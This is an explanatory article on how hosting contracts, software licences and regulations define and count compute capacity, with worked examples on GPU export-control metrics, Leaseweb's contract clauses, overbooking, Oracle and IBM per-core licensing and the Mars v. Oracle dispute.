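# How contracts and laws define compute capacity: physical and logical allocation of processing power

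## How processing power is owned, divided and counted

Compute capacity is the processing power available to someone over a period of time. Law Insider's *Compute Capacity definition* includes a contract clause, associated with the Dutch hosting company Leaseweb, that defines it as "the physical or logical allocation of storage or processing power". The clause covers both a rack of servers allocated to one customer and a share of a rack that software divides among many customers. It leaves open whether the physical or logical count governs when they differ, and who has the capacity when one company owns the machines, another runs them and a third rents them.

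How processing power is defined and counted has financial and legal consequences. Hosting companies and software vendors bill by the amount of processing power a customer has. Accountants have to decide whether a long contract for it is a lease. Governments restrict the export of powerful chips, and some have adopted or proposed duties for companies that run, rent out or supply electricity to large numbers of them.

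### From chip to data center

The chip is the smallest piece of hardware that most of these rules cover. An ordinary server's main chip, the CPU, has several cores, each of which can run its own stream of instructions. AI work runs mostly on graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. The H100, a data center GPU made by the American company NVIDIA, is a convenient example because its specifications are public and detailed, though NVIDIA has since released faster chips.

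NVIDIA lists H100 servers with four or eight GPUs, and a link called NVLink moves up to 900 gigabytes per second between the GPUs inside a server. A slower network, often InfiniBand, connects the servers into a cluster. A thousand GPUs in a thousand separate offices have the same theoretical total speed as a thousand in one hall, but they cannot efficiently train one large AI model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training.

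The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Technical glossary for the resource allocation competitions*, written for academics applying for time on the country's shared research machines, defines a cluster as a group of connected servers that a scheduling program manages as a unit. Contracts can define the term more narrowly, as in Leaseweb's *Services Specifications* (2024), which uses it only for a set of machines managed by Kubernetes, a program for running applications.

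The data center is the level above the cluster and consists of the building, its power supply and its cooling. One building may house several clusters, and an operator with a fast enough private network can run machines in two buildings as a single cluster.

### How software divides the machines

Physical allocation means assigning identifiable hardware, such as a particular chip, server or data hall, to one user. The *Service Definition Document* (2024) of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, describes a dedicated server as a machine that gives one user all of its memory, storage and computing power. Logical allocation means assigning a share of the hardware through software, without tying the user to particular machines. For example, the Japanese version of Leaseweb's *Service Level Agreement* defines its "Virtual Data Center" as "a logically isolated allocation of virtualized compute, storage,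 and network resources". The customer gets something that works like a private data center, although no particular part of any building corresponds to it.

The program that usually does the dividing is a hypervisor. It runs on a physical server and splits it into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. Cloud companies rent these out under the name of instances and give each one a number of virtual processors, or vCPUs. To the operating system inside the instance, each vCPU looks like one physical core. Underneath, the hypervisor switches the real cores back and forth between virtual machines many times a second, and it can often move a virtual machine to another server without interrupting it. (Some contracts use "hypervisor" for the server itself. One sample sentence that Law Insider prints under the opening definition requires the customer to leave the capacity of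 "one (1) hypervisor" unused as a reserve.)

Most virtual machines are idle much of the time, so a provider can sell more vCPUs than its hardware could run at full load at once, a practice called overbooking. A provider that sells 256 vCPUs on a server able to run 64 has overbooked it four to one. Under clauses in Law Insider's *Common use of Cloud Services Clause in Contracts*, Leaseweb provides public cloud capacity "on a shared basis" and can treat a customer's use as unfair if it exceeds the overbooking factor in a way that may slow down others.

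The amount of work a vCPU can do also varies. Equinix's *MPC Flex Service Description* offers "Optimized" and "Full" vCPUs, so the number of vCPUs alone does not show what the customer has bought. Cloud companies have tried to fix the quantity by defining their own units. Berry's *What is Compute?* gives the example of Amazon's Elastic Compute Unit, a logical share of processing power equal to that of a physical chip, a 1.0 to 1.2 gigahertz server processor from 2007.

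Operators can divide GPUs too. The H100's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature splits one chip into as many as seven isolated parts with about 10 gigabytes of memory each. PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a reseller's copy of the datasheet, presents this as a way to serve several tenants from one chip. If the chip is split seven ways, someone counting hardware would find one GPU, while the operator's software would show seven. By contrast, a virtual machine for AI training commonly comes with all eight GPUs of a server. The logical and physical counts then agree at any given moment, but the customer has no right to that particular server.

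Large research clusters often use a job scheduler instead of permanent shares. A user submits a job, which is a piece of work with a request for a certain number of cores or GPUs, an amount of memory and a number of hours. The scheduler queues the job and starts it when enough hardware is free. A research group on such a system receives a place in the order of priority. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada describes CPU and GPU allocations on the Canadian machines as "not maxima but targets for average usage". A group with an allocation of ten GPUs may run thirty in a quiet month or only five in a busy one, and the Alliance does not make up the shortfall. Heavy recent use lowers a group's priority, but this effect fades over time, and the Alliance's advice in its glossary to a group that has used up its total is to "just keep working".

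For cloud allocations from the same organisation, the number of vCPUs is instead a hard limit on what the group can use. An "allocation of 100" can therefore be a limit or an expected average, depending on the service, and neither guarantees the group a hundred particular processors.

### Capacity and use

Computing capacity is measured as a rate and use as a total, just as a power station's capacity is measured in megawatts and the electricity it has delivered in megawatt-hours. The usual rate for AI chips is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Manufacturers write the rate as FLOPS, where the capital S stands for "per second" but is easy to misread as a plural.

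The same chip has several such rates, because it can work with numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. US export controls deal with this by multiplying the rate by the length of the number in bits. The result is total processing performance, or TPP, and the definition is in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a notice from the export-control office of the US Commerce Department:

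TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the highest number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, that the manufacturer claims for the chip, regardless of what the chip achieves in practice. A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. The factor of 2 reflects the datasheet convention of counting each step as two operations, so a datasheet figure in FLOPS or TOPS already includes it. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

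For the H100, NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk. The footnote explains that this is the figure "with sparsity" and that the rate without it is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut for models in which a regular pattern of the numbers has been set to zero: the chip skips the zeros and finishes in half the time. The export rule takes the figure for dense calculations, those without the shortcut. So:

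1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100 thus has a TPP of roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, the dense rate is about 990 trillion operations a second, and 990 × 16 gives almost the same result. With 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, the chip manages only 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 4,288, but the rule uses the highest value. The top category of controlled chips starts at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's figure. Anyone who uses the asterisked number, or doubles a datasheet figure that already includes the factor of 2, will get twice the correct TPP.

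TPP is a property of the chip and does not depend on whether the chip is in use. It can also be added up across chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a US rule of November 2026 on remote access uses a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The sum ignores memory and networking, so a thousand GPUs have the same total whether they are scattered or in one hall.

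Electric power is another measure of capacity, and the easiest for utilities and planners to obtain, but it tracks computing only loosely. NVIDIA sells one version of the H100 that draws up to 700 watts and another, the H100 NVL, that draws at most 400. By the same arithmetic as above, the NVL has a TPP of about 13,400, which is 84 percent of the 700-watt version's TPP for 57 percent of the power. A hall of 700-watt H100s can therefore draw more power than a hall of NVLs while having a lower total TPP.

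Use can be measured by time or by work done. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so eight GPUs running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. It is mainly a billing unit, and a customer who leaves a rented GPU idle normally still pays for the hour. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada counts in GPU-years, which can be one GPU for a year or twelve for a month, and weights them by GPU model. A year on NVIDIA's A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory counts as 4 units, and a year on the much older P100 counts as 1. Without such weights, equal numbers of GPU-hours can represent very different amounts of computation.

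The European Union's AI Act measures the total computation used to train a model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the Act as amended to July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP in total. That puts the model in the class with "systemic risk", which carries extra duties for its provider. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision and can change the threshold.

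This rule applies to a model based on the computation used to train it, so no amount of hardware triggers it by itself. One H100 running 8-bit calculations at its full dense rate would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations. A thousand would need 58 days and a hundred would need 19 months, so a smaller fleet can still reach the threshold if it runs for longer. Real training runs take longer than these figures because chips do not sustain their peak rate. Article 51 also specifies no bit length, so on its wording an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Switching an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore doubles the rate at which operations add up but leaves the chip's TPP unchanged.

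Rules on capacity and rules on use need different evidence. An inspector can check capacity from purchase records, a walk through the building or an electricity meter. Checking use requires knowing what the chips were computing and for how long, and the party with the chips may not know. For example, NVIDIA's H100 has a feature called confidential computing, which isolates a customer's whole workload in protected hardware. An operator can then see who is renting a GPU but not what runs on it.

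### Four possible holders

A rule about capacity must also identify the holder of that capacity, who may be the owner, the operator, the tenant or the end user. Suppose a finance company buys GPUs and leases them to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer, whose chatbot a law firm uses. The finance company is the owner and can sell the chips. The cloud company is the operator, which runs the chips and decides where each customer's work goes. The developer is the tenant and chooses what to compute. The law firm is the end user and receives the chatbot's answers but has no control over the hardware. In ordinary speech, all four could claim to "have" computing power, and a survey that asked each of them would count the same chips four times. Hosting contracts already make some of these distinctions. Leaseweb's *B2B Sales Contract Schedule Policies* (2023), for instance, distinguish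 the customer from the "End-User" who receives the customer's files.

How much capacity the tenant holds depends on the contract. Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (2026), a law firm's advice to customers, warns that cloud contracts often use the word "capacity" without defining it clearly. A customer who reserves capacity expects it to be there when needed, while one who buys on demand gets whatever is available at the time. A committed-use discount lowers the price in return for a promise to spend, but does not necessarily set any machine aside. Morgan Lewis adds that if a contract is vague about whether resources are shared or dedicated, the customer can be disappointed even when the provider believes it has done all it promised.

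### The example cluster

The following cluster is invented. It gives the definitions in contracts and laws a common set of facts to count.

An operator owns 2,000 H100-class GPUs in 250 servers of eight. Of these, 1,200 GPUs are at Site 1 and 800 are at Site 2, and a private network connects the two sites. Customer A has reserved 600 GPUs at Site 1 for three years. Customer B, a company headquartered in China, rents 504 GPUs at Site 1 and 400 at Site 2 as virtual machines. The operator sells the remaining 496 on demand. The operator is also the owner, while A and B are tenants and may have end users of their own.

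| | GPUs at Site 1 | GPUs at Site 2 | All GPUs | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0.84 MW |
| Customer B | 504 | 400 | 904 | 1.27 MW |
| On demand | 96 | 400 | 496 | 0.69 MW |
| Whole cluster | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 2.80 MW |

The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. The chip itself can draw 700 watts, and the other 700 watts are its share of the power used by the server's CPUs, memory and network equipment. Cooling and losses in the building's electrical system add to this.

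## A hosting contract that defines compute capacity: Leaseweb

Leaseweb rents dedicated servers, virtual machines and private clouds to businesses, and its standard contract defines "Compute Capacity". According to the company's web page *Sales Contract* (2025), the contract generally consists of four documents. The Sales Terms and Conditions apply to every order, and the Services Specifications describe each service. The Policies limit how customers may use the services, and the Service Level Agreement sets performance targets and the credits a customer may get if Leaseweb misses them. A separate Contract Overview lists what the customer has ordered. The Services Specifications contain the definition of "Compute Capacity", and the Policies also rely on it.

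### The "physical or logical" wording

Law Insider, which collects clauses from published contracts, defines compute capacity as "the physical or logical allocation of storage or processing power", but gives no date or source contract for the definition. The sample sentences below it closely match Leaseweb's terms, and one, about leaving a hypervisor unused, appears word for word in Leaseweb's US specifications of January 2024. However, those specifications and Leaseweb's Japanese specifications of July 2023 define the term differently from Law Insider. The wording may come from an older Leaseweb contract or from another company with similar terms. Law Insider found the accompanying fair-use clause on Leaseweb's own site and also on certria.com and nl.object-storage.io.

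Because the definition allows capacity to be "physical or logical", a provider can supply either eight cores in an identifiable server or eight vCPUs on a shared one. The definition sets no conversion rate between cores and vCPUs. It also doesn't rule out counting both, so the same server could appear as hardware in one list and as virtual machines in another.

"Allocation" refers to what the provider has assigned, whether or not the customer uses it. The word does not imply exclusive use, so a provider could assign the same processor to several customers and each would have compute capacity.

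Leaseweb's definition of compute capacity as "storage or processing power" is broader than the ordinary meaning of the term. Under it, a customer who rents ten terabytes of disk space and no processor has compute capacity. Whether memory counts is less clear, since engineers sometimes call it a form of storage and sometimes treat it as separate. The definition also has no unit. Ten terabytes and ten cores are both capacity but can't be added together, and a promise of "twice the capacity" means little until another document supplies a measure.

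### The definition since 2023

The US specifications of January 2024 and Leaseweb's current ones, dated September 2026, both define Compute Capacity as the processor power and memory that "is being used to run an OS [operating system] on an Instance". The wording on Law Insider covers storage instead of memory and includes the words "physical or logical" and "allocation", which both specifications omit.

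Like the Japanese specifications of 2023, Leaseweb's Dutch specifications of September 2026 have "is used" instead of "is being used". "Is used" can describe what a processor is for, while "is being used" describes what it is doing now. The difference may well be accidental, but it matters when a machine is switched off, because only "is used" could still apply to its processor.

Under this definition, only an Instance has Compute Capacity, and an Instance has to be virtual. A dedicated server on which the customer installs an operating system directly therefore has none, even if it is much more powerful than a virtual machine. Read literally, the definition also leaves out GPUs, because it mentions only the CPU and memory.

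The specifications do not need a single measure of capacity, because the company sells its services in different units:

| Service (US, September 2026) | What the customer orders | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Instances with agreed Compute Capacity, memory, storage and internet connection | Shared |
| Single-tenant private cloud | A number of hypervisors, meaning servers | For one customer |
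| Multi-tenant private cloud | A number of vCPUs, with memory and storage | Shared |
| Dedicated equipment | A server with agreed technical specifications | For one customer, sometimes in a shared rack |

### Testing the definition against the clauses

Clause 18.1 of the Leaseweb specifications of September 2026 requires the Contract Overview to state each instance's Compute Capacity and, separately, its memory. Since the definition of Compute Capacity already includes memory, an instance with eight vCPUs and 32 gigabytes of memory would have its memory listed twice. In this clause, "Compute Capacity" is best read as meaning only the processors. Clause 19.2, on private clouds, uses the phrase "Compute (CPU and Memory) Capacity". The 2024 version of that clause listed compute and memory capacity separately, so the company changed clause 19.2 to match the definition but left clause 18.1 unchanged.

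Under clause 18.10, a customer pays for an instance, whether it is on or off, until the customer deletes it. An instance that is off runs no operating system, so on a literal reading of the definition it has no Compute Capacity. The bill stays the same because the charge is for "Instance usage", not Compute Capacity. The customer is therefore paying for something the definition leaves out, a place on the platform that is kept until the customer gives it up. The clause does not specify whether Leaseweb must hold processors free for the instance while it is off.

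Clause 17.3 lets the company change the virtualization technology during the contract, provided that fees do not rise unreasonably and that Compute Capacity, memory and storage do not fall. Suppose it moves an instance with eight vCPUs from a server overbooked two to one to a server overbooked four to one. The customer still has eight vCPUs, but when every customer is busy, an equal share of the server drops from four processors to two. Clause 17.3 does not specify whether capacity means the number of vCPUs or the work they can do, so it leaves unclear whether this move reduces capacity.

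The contract does give some protection on hardware quality. Customers choose a "Vintage", which determines the CPU generation and models on offer. If Leaseweb cannot deliver that Vintage, it must make its best efforts to supply a newer one at the same price (clause 18.14). For dedicated equipment, Leaseweb may substitute a server that it considers equivalent or better. This right also affects whether such a contract is a lease.

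For the private cloud, clause 17.3 protects the resources of the "Private Cloud Resource Pool" instead. The 2024 specifications defined this as a pool of compute and storage capacity. The 2026 definitions no longer include the term, although the clause still uses it.

### Spare capacity for failures

A customer of the single-tenant private cloud orders whole servers and can divide them into virtual machines as it likes. Clause 19.2 requires the customer to leave one server's worth of capacity unused. This rule is known as N+1, where N is the number of servers needed for the work. If a server breaks down or needs maintenance, its virtual machines can then move to the others.

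A customer with four servers may therefore use the equivalent of three. If each server can run 64 streams of instructions at once, the customer has ordered capacity for 256 streams and may use 192. In a twenty-server cloud, the reserve would be only a twentieth of the total instead of a quarter.

Leaseweb's 2024 specifications required at least four servers for production work, meaning anything other than testing and development. Storage and networking used some of those servers' processing power, so the customer had somewhat less than three servers' worth for its applications. The 2026 version allows three servers if the data is on separate cloud storage but still requires at least four if it is on the servers themselves. A customer may order fewer only for testing and development, and Leaseweb takes no responsibility for disruption or data loss if the hardware then fails.

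Clause 19.2 requires the customer to keep some Compute Capacity unused as a reserve, but the contract's definition of Compute Capacity covers only capacity in use. The clause makes sense only if the term means the processing power the servers could provide, which is closer to the everyday meaning and to the wording on Law Insider.

### How overbooking works

The reserve leaves a customer with less usable capacity than its hardware has. Overbooking on shared servers makes the nominal capacity larger than the hardware's actual capacity.

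Take a server with 32 cores, each able to run two streams of instructions, called threads, at the same time. It can run 64 threads. The provider sells these four times over, as 256 vCPUs, to 32 customers with eight vCPUs each. If the other customers are idle, one customer can use eight threads. If all 32 are busy and the hypervisor shares the time equally, each gets the equivalent of two:

8 × 64 / 256 = 2

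So each customer has eight vCPUs on paper, up to eight threads at quiet times and two at the busiest.

How often the server runs short depends on how busy the customers are. Suppose each customer needs all eight vCPUs 15 percent of the time and none the rest of the time, and that their busy periods are independent. On average, about five customers are busy and total demand is about 38 threads. The server runs short when nine or more are busy at once, which happens about 4 percent of the time. If each customer is busy 25 percent of the time instead, average demand is exactly 64 threads and the server runs short about 41 percent of the time. Real customers tend to be busy during the same hours, which makes shortages more frequent than in this calculation.

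In clause 20.4 of the 2026 specifications, Leaseweb warns customers of its multi-tenant private cloud about this problem, which engineers call the "noisy neighbor" effect. The company takes "reasonable measures" to limit it, and the customer accepts that it can happen. Clause 20.3 describes each customer's virtual data center as "fully isolated" from the others. The contract therefore treats customers' systems as separate but does not guarantee that one customer's work will never slow down another's.

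### The fair-use clause

Under Leaseweb's *Policies* (2023, version for US customers), fair use of the public cloud depends on the "overbooking factor" and the effect on other systems.

The factor describes a whole server or platform, so it is unclear how one customer's use can exceed it. The most natural reading is that, with a factor of four, each customer is entitled to use a quarter of its vCPUs on average. A customer with eight vCPUs could then use two on average, and more when this does not affect anyone else.

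The Policies refer to the Services Specifications for the factor, but neither the definitions nor the cloud chapters of the US specifications of January 2024 and September 2026 contain one. A customer therefore cannot calculate the limit from those clauses.

The company also decides whether the use may affect others. Older, undated versions of the clause on Law Insider left this to the company's "reasonable opinion", and some later ones to its reasonable discretion. By 2023 the clause left it to the company's "sole discretion". A customer could challenge an opinion as unreasonable, but has much less basis for challenging a decision made at the company's sole discretion. If a customer breaches the Policies, the company may limit, suspend or terminate a service.

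Other hosting companies publish figures. Eurohoster's *Fair Use Policy* (2024) recommends that customers keep their average processor use below 50 percent over a day and 30 percent over a week. For a customer with eight vCPUs, the weekly limit is 2.4 vCPUs, close to the two in the example above. Customers with no more than six vCPUs and 300 megabits per second of bandwidth in total are exempt. Leafcloud also reserves the right to set fair-use thresholds for compute capacity, and promises to publish them in its product documentation or on its pricing page.

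Dedicated servers have a fair-use rule too, although no other customer shares their processors. Under the 2023 Policies, a customer's use is unfair if it exceeds the agreed electric power in a way that may affect others in the same rack. For customers who place their own machines in the company's data centers, the 2026 specifications include 1.4 kilovolt-amperes per rack unless the parties agree otherwise. One eight-GPU server from the example cluster would draw 11.2 kilowatts, about eight times as much, so a customer could own such a server and not have enough power to run it.

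### Adding up what customers have

The 32 customers in the example have 256 vCPUs between them, on a server that can run 64 threads. Each contract is accurate on its own terms, but adding up their vCPUs gives four times the server's physical capacity.

Resale can increase the total further. Leaseweb publishes separate terms for resellers, who may divide what they rent in the same way. If a reseller rented all 256 vCPUs and sold each of them four times, its customers would have 1,024 vCPUs on the same 64 threads. Adding up the capacity reported by the provider, the reseller and the final customers would then give 1,344.

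Dividing the total by the overbooking factor corrects the error only if the factor is known for each server, and the factor can change whenever the provider moves a virtual machine. Adding up contracts can also undercount capacity, because servers that the provider has not yet rented out or keeps in reserve appear in no customer's contract. The reliable way to find the physical total is to count the hardware once, at the operator, and use the contracts only to find out who may use the hardware.

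### The provider's case and the customer's difficulty

Loose wording lets a hosting company replace old processors, move virtual machines away from a failing server and change its software without renegotiating thousands of contracts. Overbooking also lowers costs. In the example, the provider would need four such servers to give every customer eight threads of its own, and with customers busy 15 percent of the time, those servers would be idle for most of the day. The fair-use clause protects the other 31 customers as well as the company.

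The clause can allow more use than a fixed limit would. A customer who runs eight vCPUs at full load all week on a quiet server exceeds Eurohoster's recommended average but does not breach Leaseweb's clause if nobody else is affected. Customers who need a firm amount can pay for dedicated hardware. Data Centre Solutions' *LeaseWeb launches flat fee CloudStack powered private cloud platform in the US*, an undated trade report, lists private cloud resources reserved for individual clients "with no overbooking" among the selling points.

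Customers of the shared services have little to hold the provider to. Morgan Lewis' *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* (2026) warns that an imprecise definition of capacity can affect whether customers can run their work as planned. Leaseweb's contract defines the term, but only by identifying the kind of resource. The Contract Overview gives the amount, and neither the definition nor clause 18.1 requires it to state how much work a vCPU must be able to do. If an application slows down, the customer has to work out whether the cause is its own software or another tenant, and Leaseweb will have supplied the agreed number of vCPUs in either case.

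A customer can ask for an upgrade at any time, subject to availability, but can reduce its order only when the contract comes up for extension. Leaseweb can change the standard terms during the contract. In 2025 it announced new versions that applied to all existing contracts after 14 days' notice. A customer who negotiates a particular definition of capacity would do well to put it in the Contract Overview, with a unit and a minimum level of performance.

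### The example cluster under Leaseweb's definitions

Leaseweb wrote these terms for billing and service levels, not for regulation. They help the parties decide what to deliver and when a customer is using too much. The 2023 Policies address export controls separately. Leaseweb can suspend a customer that fails its identity and sanctions checks, regardless of how much capacity the customer rents.

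The definitions give very different totals for the example cluster. The second column of figures below assumes that the operator splits each of its 496 on-demand GPUs into seven parts. The last column applies the 2026 definition and assumes that every customer runs virtual machines on all of its servers.

| | GPUs as hardware | GPUs and parts of GPUs as allocated by software | Servers whose CPUs and memory count |
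|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 600 | 600 | 75 |
| Customer B | 904 | 904 | 113 |
| On demand | 496 | 3,472 | 62 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,976 | 250 |

The "physical or logical" wording allows a count of either 2,000 or 4,976. The 2026 definition excludes the GPUs, even though customers would rent these machines for them. The 250 servers are a maximum, because an on-demand server counts only while a customer is running something on it. If Customer A installed its operating systems directly on its 75 reserved servers, without virtual machines, its Compute Capacity would be zero.

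## Software licences that charge by processor: Oracle and IBM

Companies that sell databases and other business software often charge for each processor core that a program can use. When the program had a server to itself, the customer could count the server's cores. Virtual machines made the count ambiguous. Flexera's *Sub-Capacity Licensing with IBM PVU, IBM VPC, and IBM Cloud Pak* gives the example of a 16-core server with a virtual machine limited to two cores. Charging for all 16 cores is called full-capacity licensing, and charging for only the two is called sub-capacity licensing.

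Leaseweb bills by the server or the instance, so it does not have to specify whether it counts physical or logical cores. A vendor that charges per core does, and its choice can change the price many times over. It also has to decide which servers to count, because a hypervisor can move a running virtual machine from one server to another. Oracle and IBM, two of the largest sellers of such software, answer these questions differently.

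### Oracle's hard and soft partitions

The licence definitions Oracle has used since December 2025 count "all processors where the Oracle Programs are installed and/or running". The customer adds up the cores on those processors, multiplies the total by a factor for the chip model and rounds up any fraction. In Oracle's *Processor Core Factor Table*, updated in January 2026, the factor is 0.5 for the listed Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC server chips, 0.25 for Ampere's chips and 1.0 for IBM's POWER10. So 64 cores need 32 licences on a Xeon server and 64 on a POWER10 server. For most products with "Standard Edition" in their names, Oracle normally counts occupied sockets (the slots that hold the chips) instead of cores.

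This definition has no rule for virtual machines, which Oracle (2022) covers in a separate Partitioning Policy. Partitioning means dividing a server's processors into sections that each work as a separate system. A hard partition physically splits a large server into smaller ones, each typically with its own processors, memory and operating system. If the customer uses a method on Oracle's approved list and sets a maximum number of cores, they need licences only for the cores in the partition.

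A soft partition limits a program through software controls that an administrator can easily change. Under its partitioning policy, Oracle does not accept soft partitioning as a way to reduce the licences needed for "any given server or cluster of servers". The policy's examples include VMware, whose hypervisor is widely used in company data centres.

Software creates some of the partitions that Oracle approves as hard. The list includes Solaris Zones with a fixed limit, which an operating system creates within itself. Oracle gives its own hypervisor, Oracle VM, as an example of soft partitioning, but counts it as hard if the customer assigns specific cores in the way Oracle prescribes. The allocation is then physical because software ties the virtual machine to identifiable hardware. Oracle accepts no technology outside its list, even one that has the same effect.

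The ability to move a program between machines can also increase the number of processors a customer must license. IBM's Live Partition Mobility moves a running partition between servers, and a customer who uses it must license every core on both the source and the destination. A container packages a program with the files it needs. Once a machine has downloaded a container image that includes Oracle software, the customer must license that machine, whether or not the program ever starts.

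Oracle accepts logical counts in some cases. On some of its own systems, customers can use "Trusted Partitions", in which two vCPUs count as one physical core. The customer licenses the highest number of vCPUs running at any one time, up to the number of physical cores in the machine. Customers must normally monitor the virtual machines with Oracle's software. Under the 2019 version of the policy, customers whose monitoring was not connected to the internet had to collect data every quarter and keep the reports for two years (Oracle, 2019). Oracle's public cloud policy also uses a logical count, treating two vCPUs on Amazon's cloud as one processor licence, although the customer cannot choose which servers Amazon uses.

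The Partitioning Policy is not part of the contract. A notice on each page describes it as educational and says it "may not be incorporated into any contract" and can change without notice. This makes it harder for Oracle to enforce the rule on soft partitions, because the customer never agreed to it. But it also puts customers with hard partitions at risk, because the policy presents their smaller processor count as an exception to the contract's definition. Without the policy, both sides can rely only on the contract's words "installed and/or running".

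### IBM's smaller count and its conditions

IBM (2024) put its rules into the contract itself, the International Passport Advantage Agreement. The default is full capacity, which means the customer must license every activated physical core in the hardware available to the program, even if virtualization software limits how many the program can use.

The same contract allows sub-capacity licensing for eligible products. Under IBM's *Virtualization Capacity (Sub-capacity) Licensing*, the customer generally licenses the highest number of virtual cores available to the program at any one time or the server's physical capacity, whichever is lower. If a provider overbooks a 32-core server and assigns 40 virtual cores to the program, the customer pays for 32.

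To get the lower count, the customer must install the IBM License Metric Tool within 90 days of first deploying the product. The tool records how many cores each virtual machine has. The customer must keep it up to date, run reports at least once a quarter, store them for two years and give them to IBM on request. The customer may not alter the tool or its reports. IBM also accepts approved tools from HCL and Flexera. A customer who does not meet these conditions must license the program at full capacity.

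IBM used to let some smaller customers count their processor capacity by hand, provided they had fewer than 1,000 employees and contractors and their servers stayed below a size limit. According to IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Terms and Conditions*, the company stopped allowing this in May 2023. Customers whose virtualization technology IBM's monitoring tool does not support must now pay for full capacity. Two customers could therefore run the same program on the same number of virtual cores and owe very different amounts because only one of them uses a hypervisor that the tool supports.

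IBM's logical count is a peak. Suppose a virtual machine has eight cores for 89 days of a 90-day quarter and 32 cores on the remaining day. Its average is about 8.3 cores:

(89 × 8 + 1 × 32) / 90 = 8.27

IBM still requires licences for 32, and the customer must buy the extra ones before making the change. IBM allows no averaging or grace period. The charge would be the same if the program sat idle on all 32 cores, because IBM licenses the capacity available to the program, not the work it does.

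IBM expects customers to analyze the tool's data, reconcile it with the licences they have bought and sign the reports. Customers who often resize or move virtual machines may have to do this every week.

### HPE's count from inside the virtual machine

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) uses a different logical count in its licence for Ezmeral, a platform for running containers. HPE counts the cores detected by the operating system on which Ezmeral runs, whether directly on a server or in a virtual machine. Customers can calculate the number from the output of lscpu, a standard Linux command, by multiplying the cores per socket by the number of sockets.

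The licence calls these "logical cores". Engineers often use that term for threads, but HPE doesn't count the extra threads a core can run. If a four-core machine shows eight vCPUs because each core runs two threads, the customer licenses four cores. The count depends partly on whether the hypervisor presents the same eight vCPUs as eight cores with one thread each or as four cores with two threads each. Under the lscpu formula, the second setting halves the count.

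HPE also does not limit its charges to the number of physical cores. If an overbooked server presents a virtual machine with more cores than the hardware has, the customer must license all of them. For a 32-core server with 40 virtual cores, HPE would charge for 40 cores and IBM for 32.

Each Ezmeral licence also covers only two terabytes of storage. A customer with eight cores and 20 terabytes would need ten licences, so the core count does not always determine the price.

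### One program on four servers

Suppose a company has a cluster of four servers with 32 cores each, 128 in total. It assigns eight cores to a virtual machine that runs one licensed program. The hypervisor can move the virtual machine to any of the four servers.

| Rule | Cores counted |
|---|---|
| Oracle, approved hard partition | 8 |
| Oracle, only the server on which the program is installed and running | 32 |
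| Oracle, every server in a VMware cluster | 128 |
| IBM, sub-capacity with an approved tool | 8 |
| IBM, full capacity, if all four servers are available to the program | 128 |
| HPE, if the virtual machine shows eight cores | 8 |

With Xeon chips and a core factor of 0.5, the three Oracle counts come to 4, 16 and 64 licences. The hard partition would have to tie the program to particular cores, so the customer would be less free to move it.

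An ordinary reading of Oracle's contract gives a count of 32, leaving out the other three servers because the program is not on them. Oracle has argued for 128 in such cases, and its argument depends on the meaning of the word "installed". IBM's texts also vary. Its web page on sub-capacity licensing refers to the cores on "the server" when it describes the charge for breaking the rules, while its *Sub-Capacity FAQs Compliance* refers to the "server/server cluster". IBM's contract itself counts the hardware available to the program.

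### Mars v. Oracle

In 2015 the confectionery company Mars sued Oracle over this question in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Much of what is known about the case comes from Mars's court filings and from lawyers and consultants who advise Oracle's customers, so Oracle's side is known mainly from its letters.

Oracle began a licence review of Mars in September 2014, according to CIO's *What does an Oracle audit look like*. The contract allowed Oracle to audit Mars's "use of the Programs" once a year, at Oracle's expense and without unreasonably interfering with the business. Between May and September 2015, Mars gave Oracle 233,089 pages of documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Mars court filings reveal extent of Oracle licence probe*. On August 21, Oracle said it also needed to know how many servers at Mars ran VMware's software, because Mars was using version 5.1 or higher. In Oracle's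 view, Mars had to license the additional servers and clusters even if they did not run Oracle programs.

Fulmer (2020), in *VMware Virtualization And The Oracle Audit*, quotes a letter in which Oracle's lawyer wrote that programs are "installed on any processors where the programs are available for use". VMware's technology could move a running program to any processor in the environment, so Oracle considered its database installed on all of them.

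Mars replied that servers without Oracle software did not show how Mars used that software and were outside the audit. According to Mondaq's *More Analysis Of The Mars vs. Oracle Case*, Oracle then issued notices of breach that threatened to end the licence after 30 days. Mars asked the court to declare Mars's obligations and to stop Oracle from ending the licence.

The court never decided the question. Oracle and Mars agreed on December 16, 2015 not to proceed, and Computer Weekly reported that they had settled out of court.

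The case shows how a dispute about counting processors can become one about access to records. Oracle wanted data about servers that had never run a program, to test whether the program could run on them. Mars could not provide those data without giving Oracle the basis for a much larger bill. In *Oracle's Newest Java Audit Demand*, Fulmer (2026), a lawyer who represents Oracle's customers, describes the same conflict in audits of Java, a programming platform that Oracle also licenses. In at least some cases, customers who want to keep paying for Java by processor or by user must first disclose their whole VMware environment. Customers who pay per employee do not have to, because that price does not depend on hardware. Fulmer writes that no court has yet ruled on Oracle's position on soft partitions.

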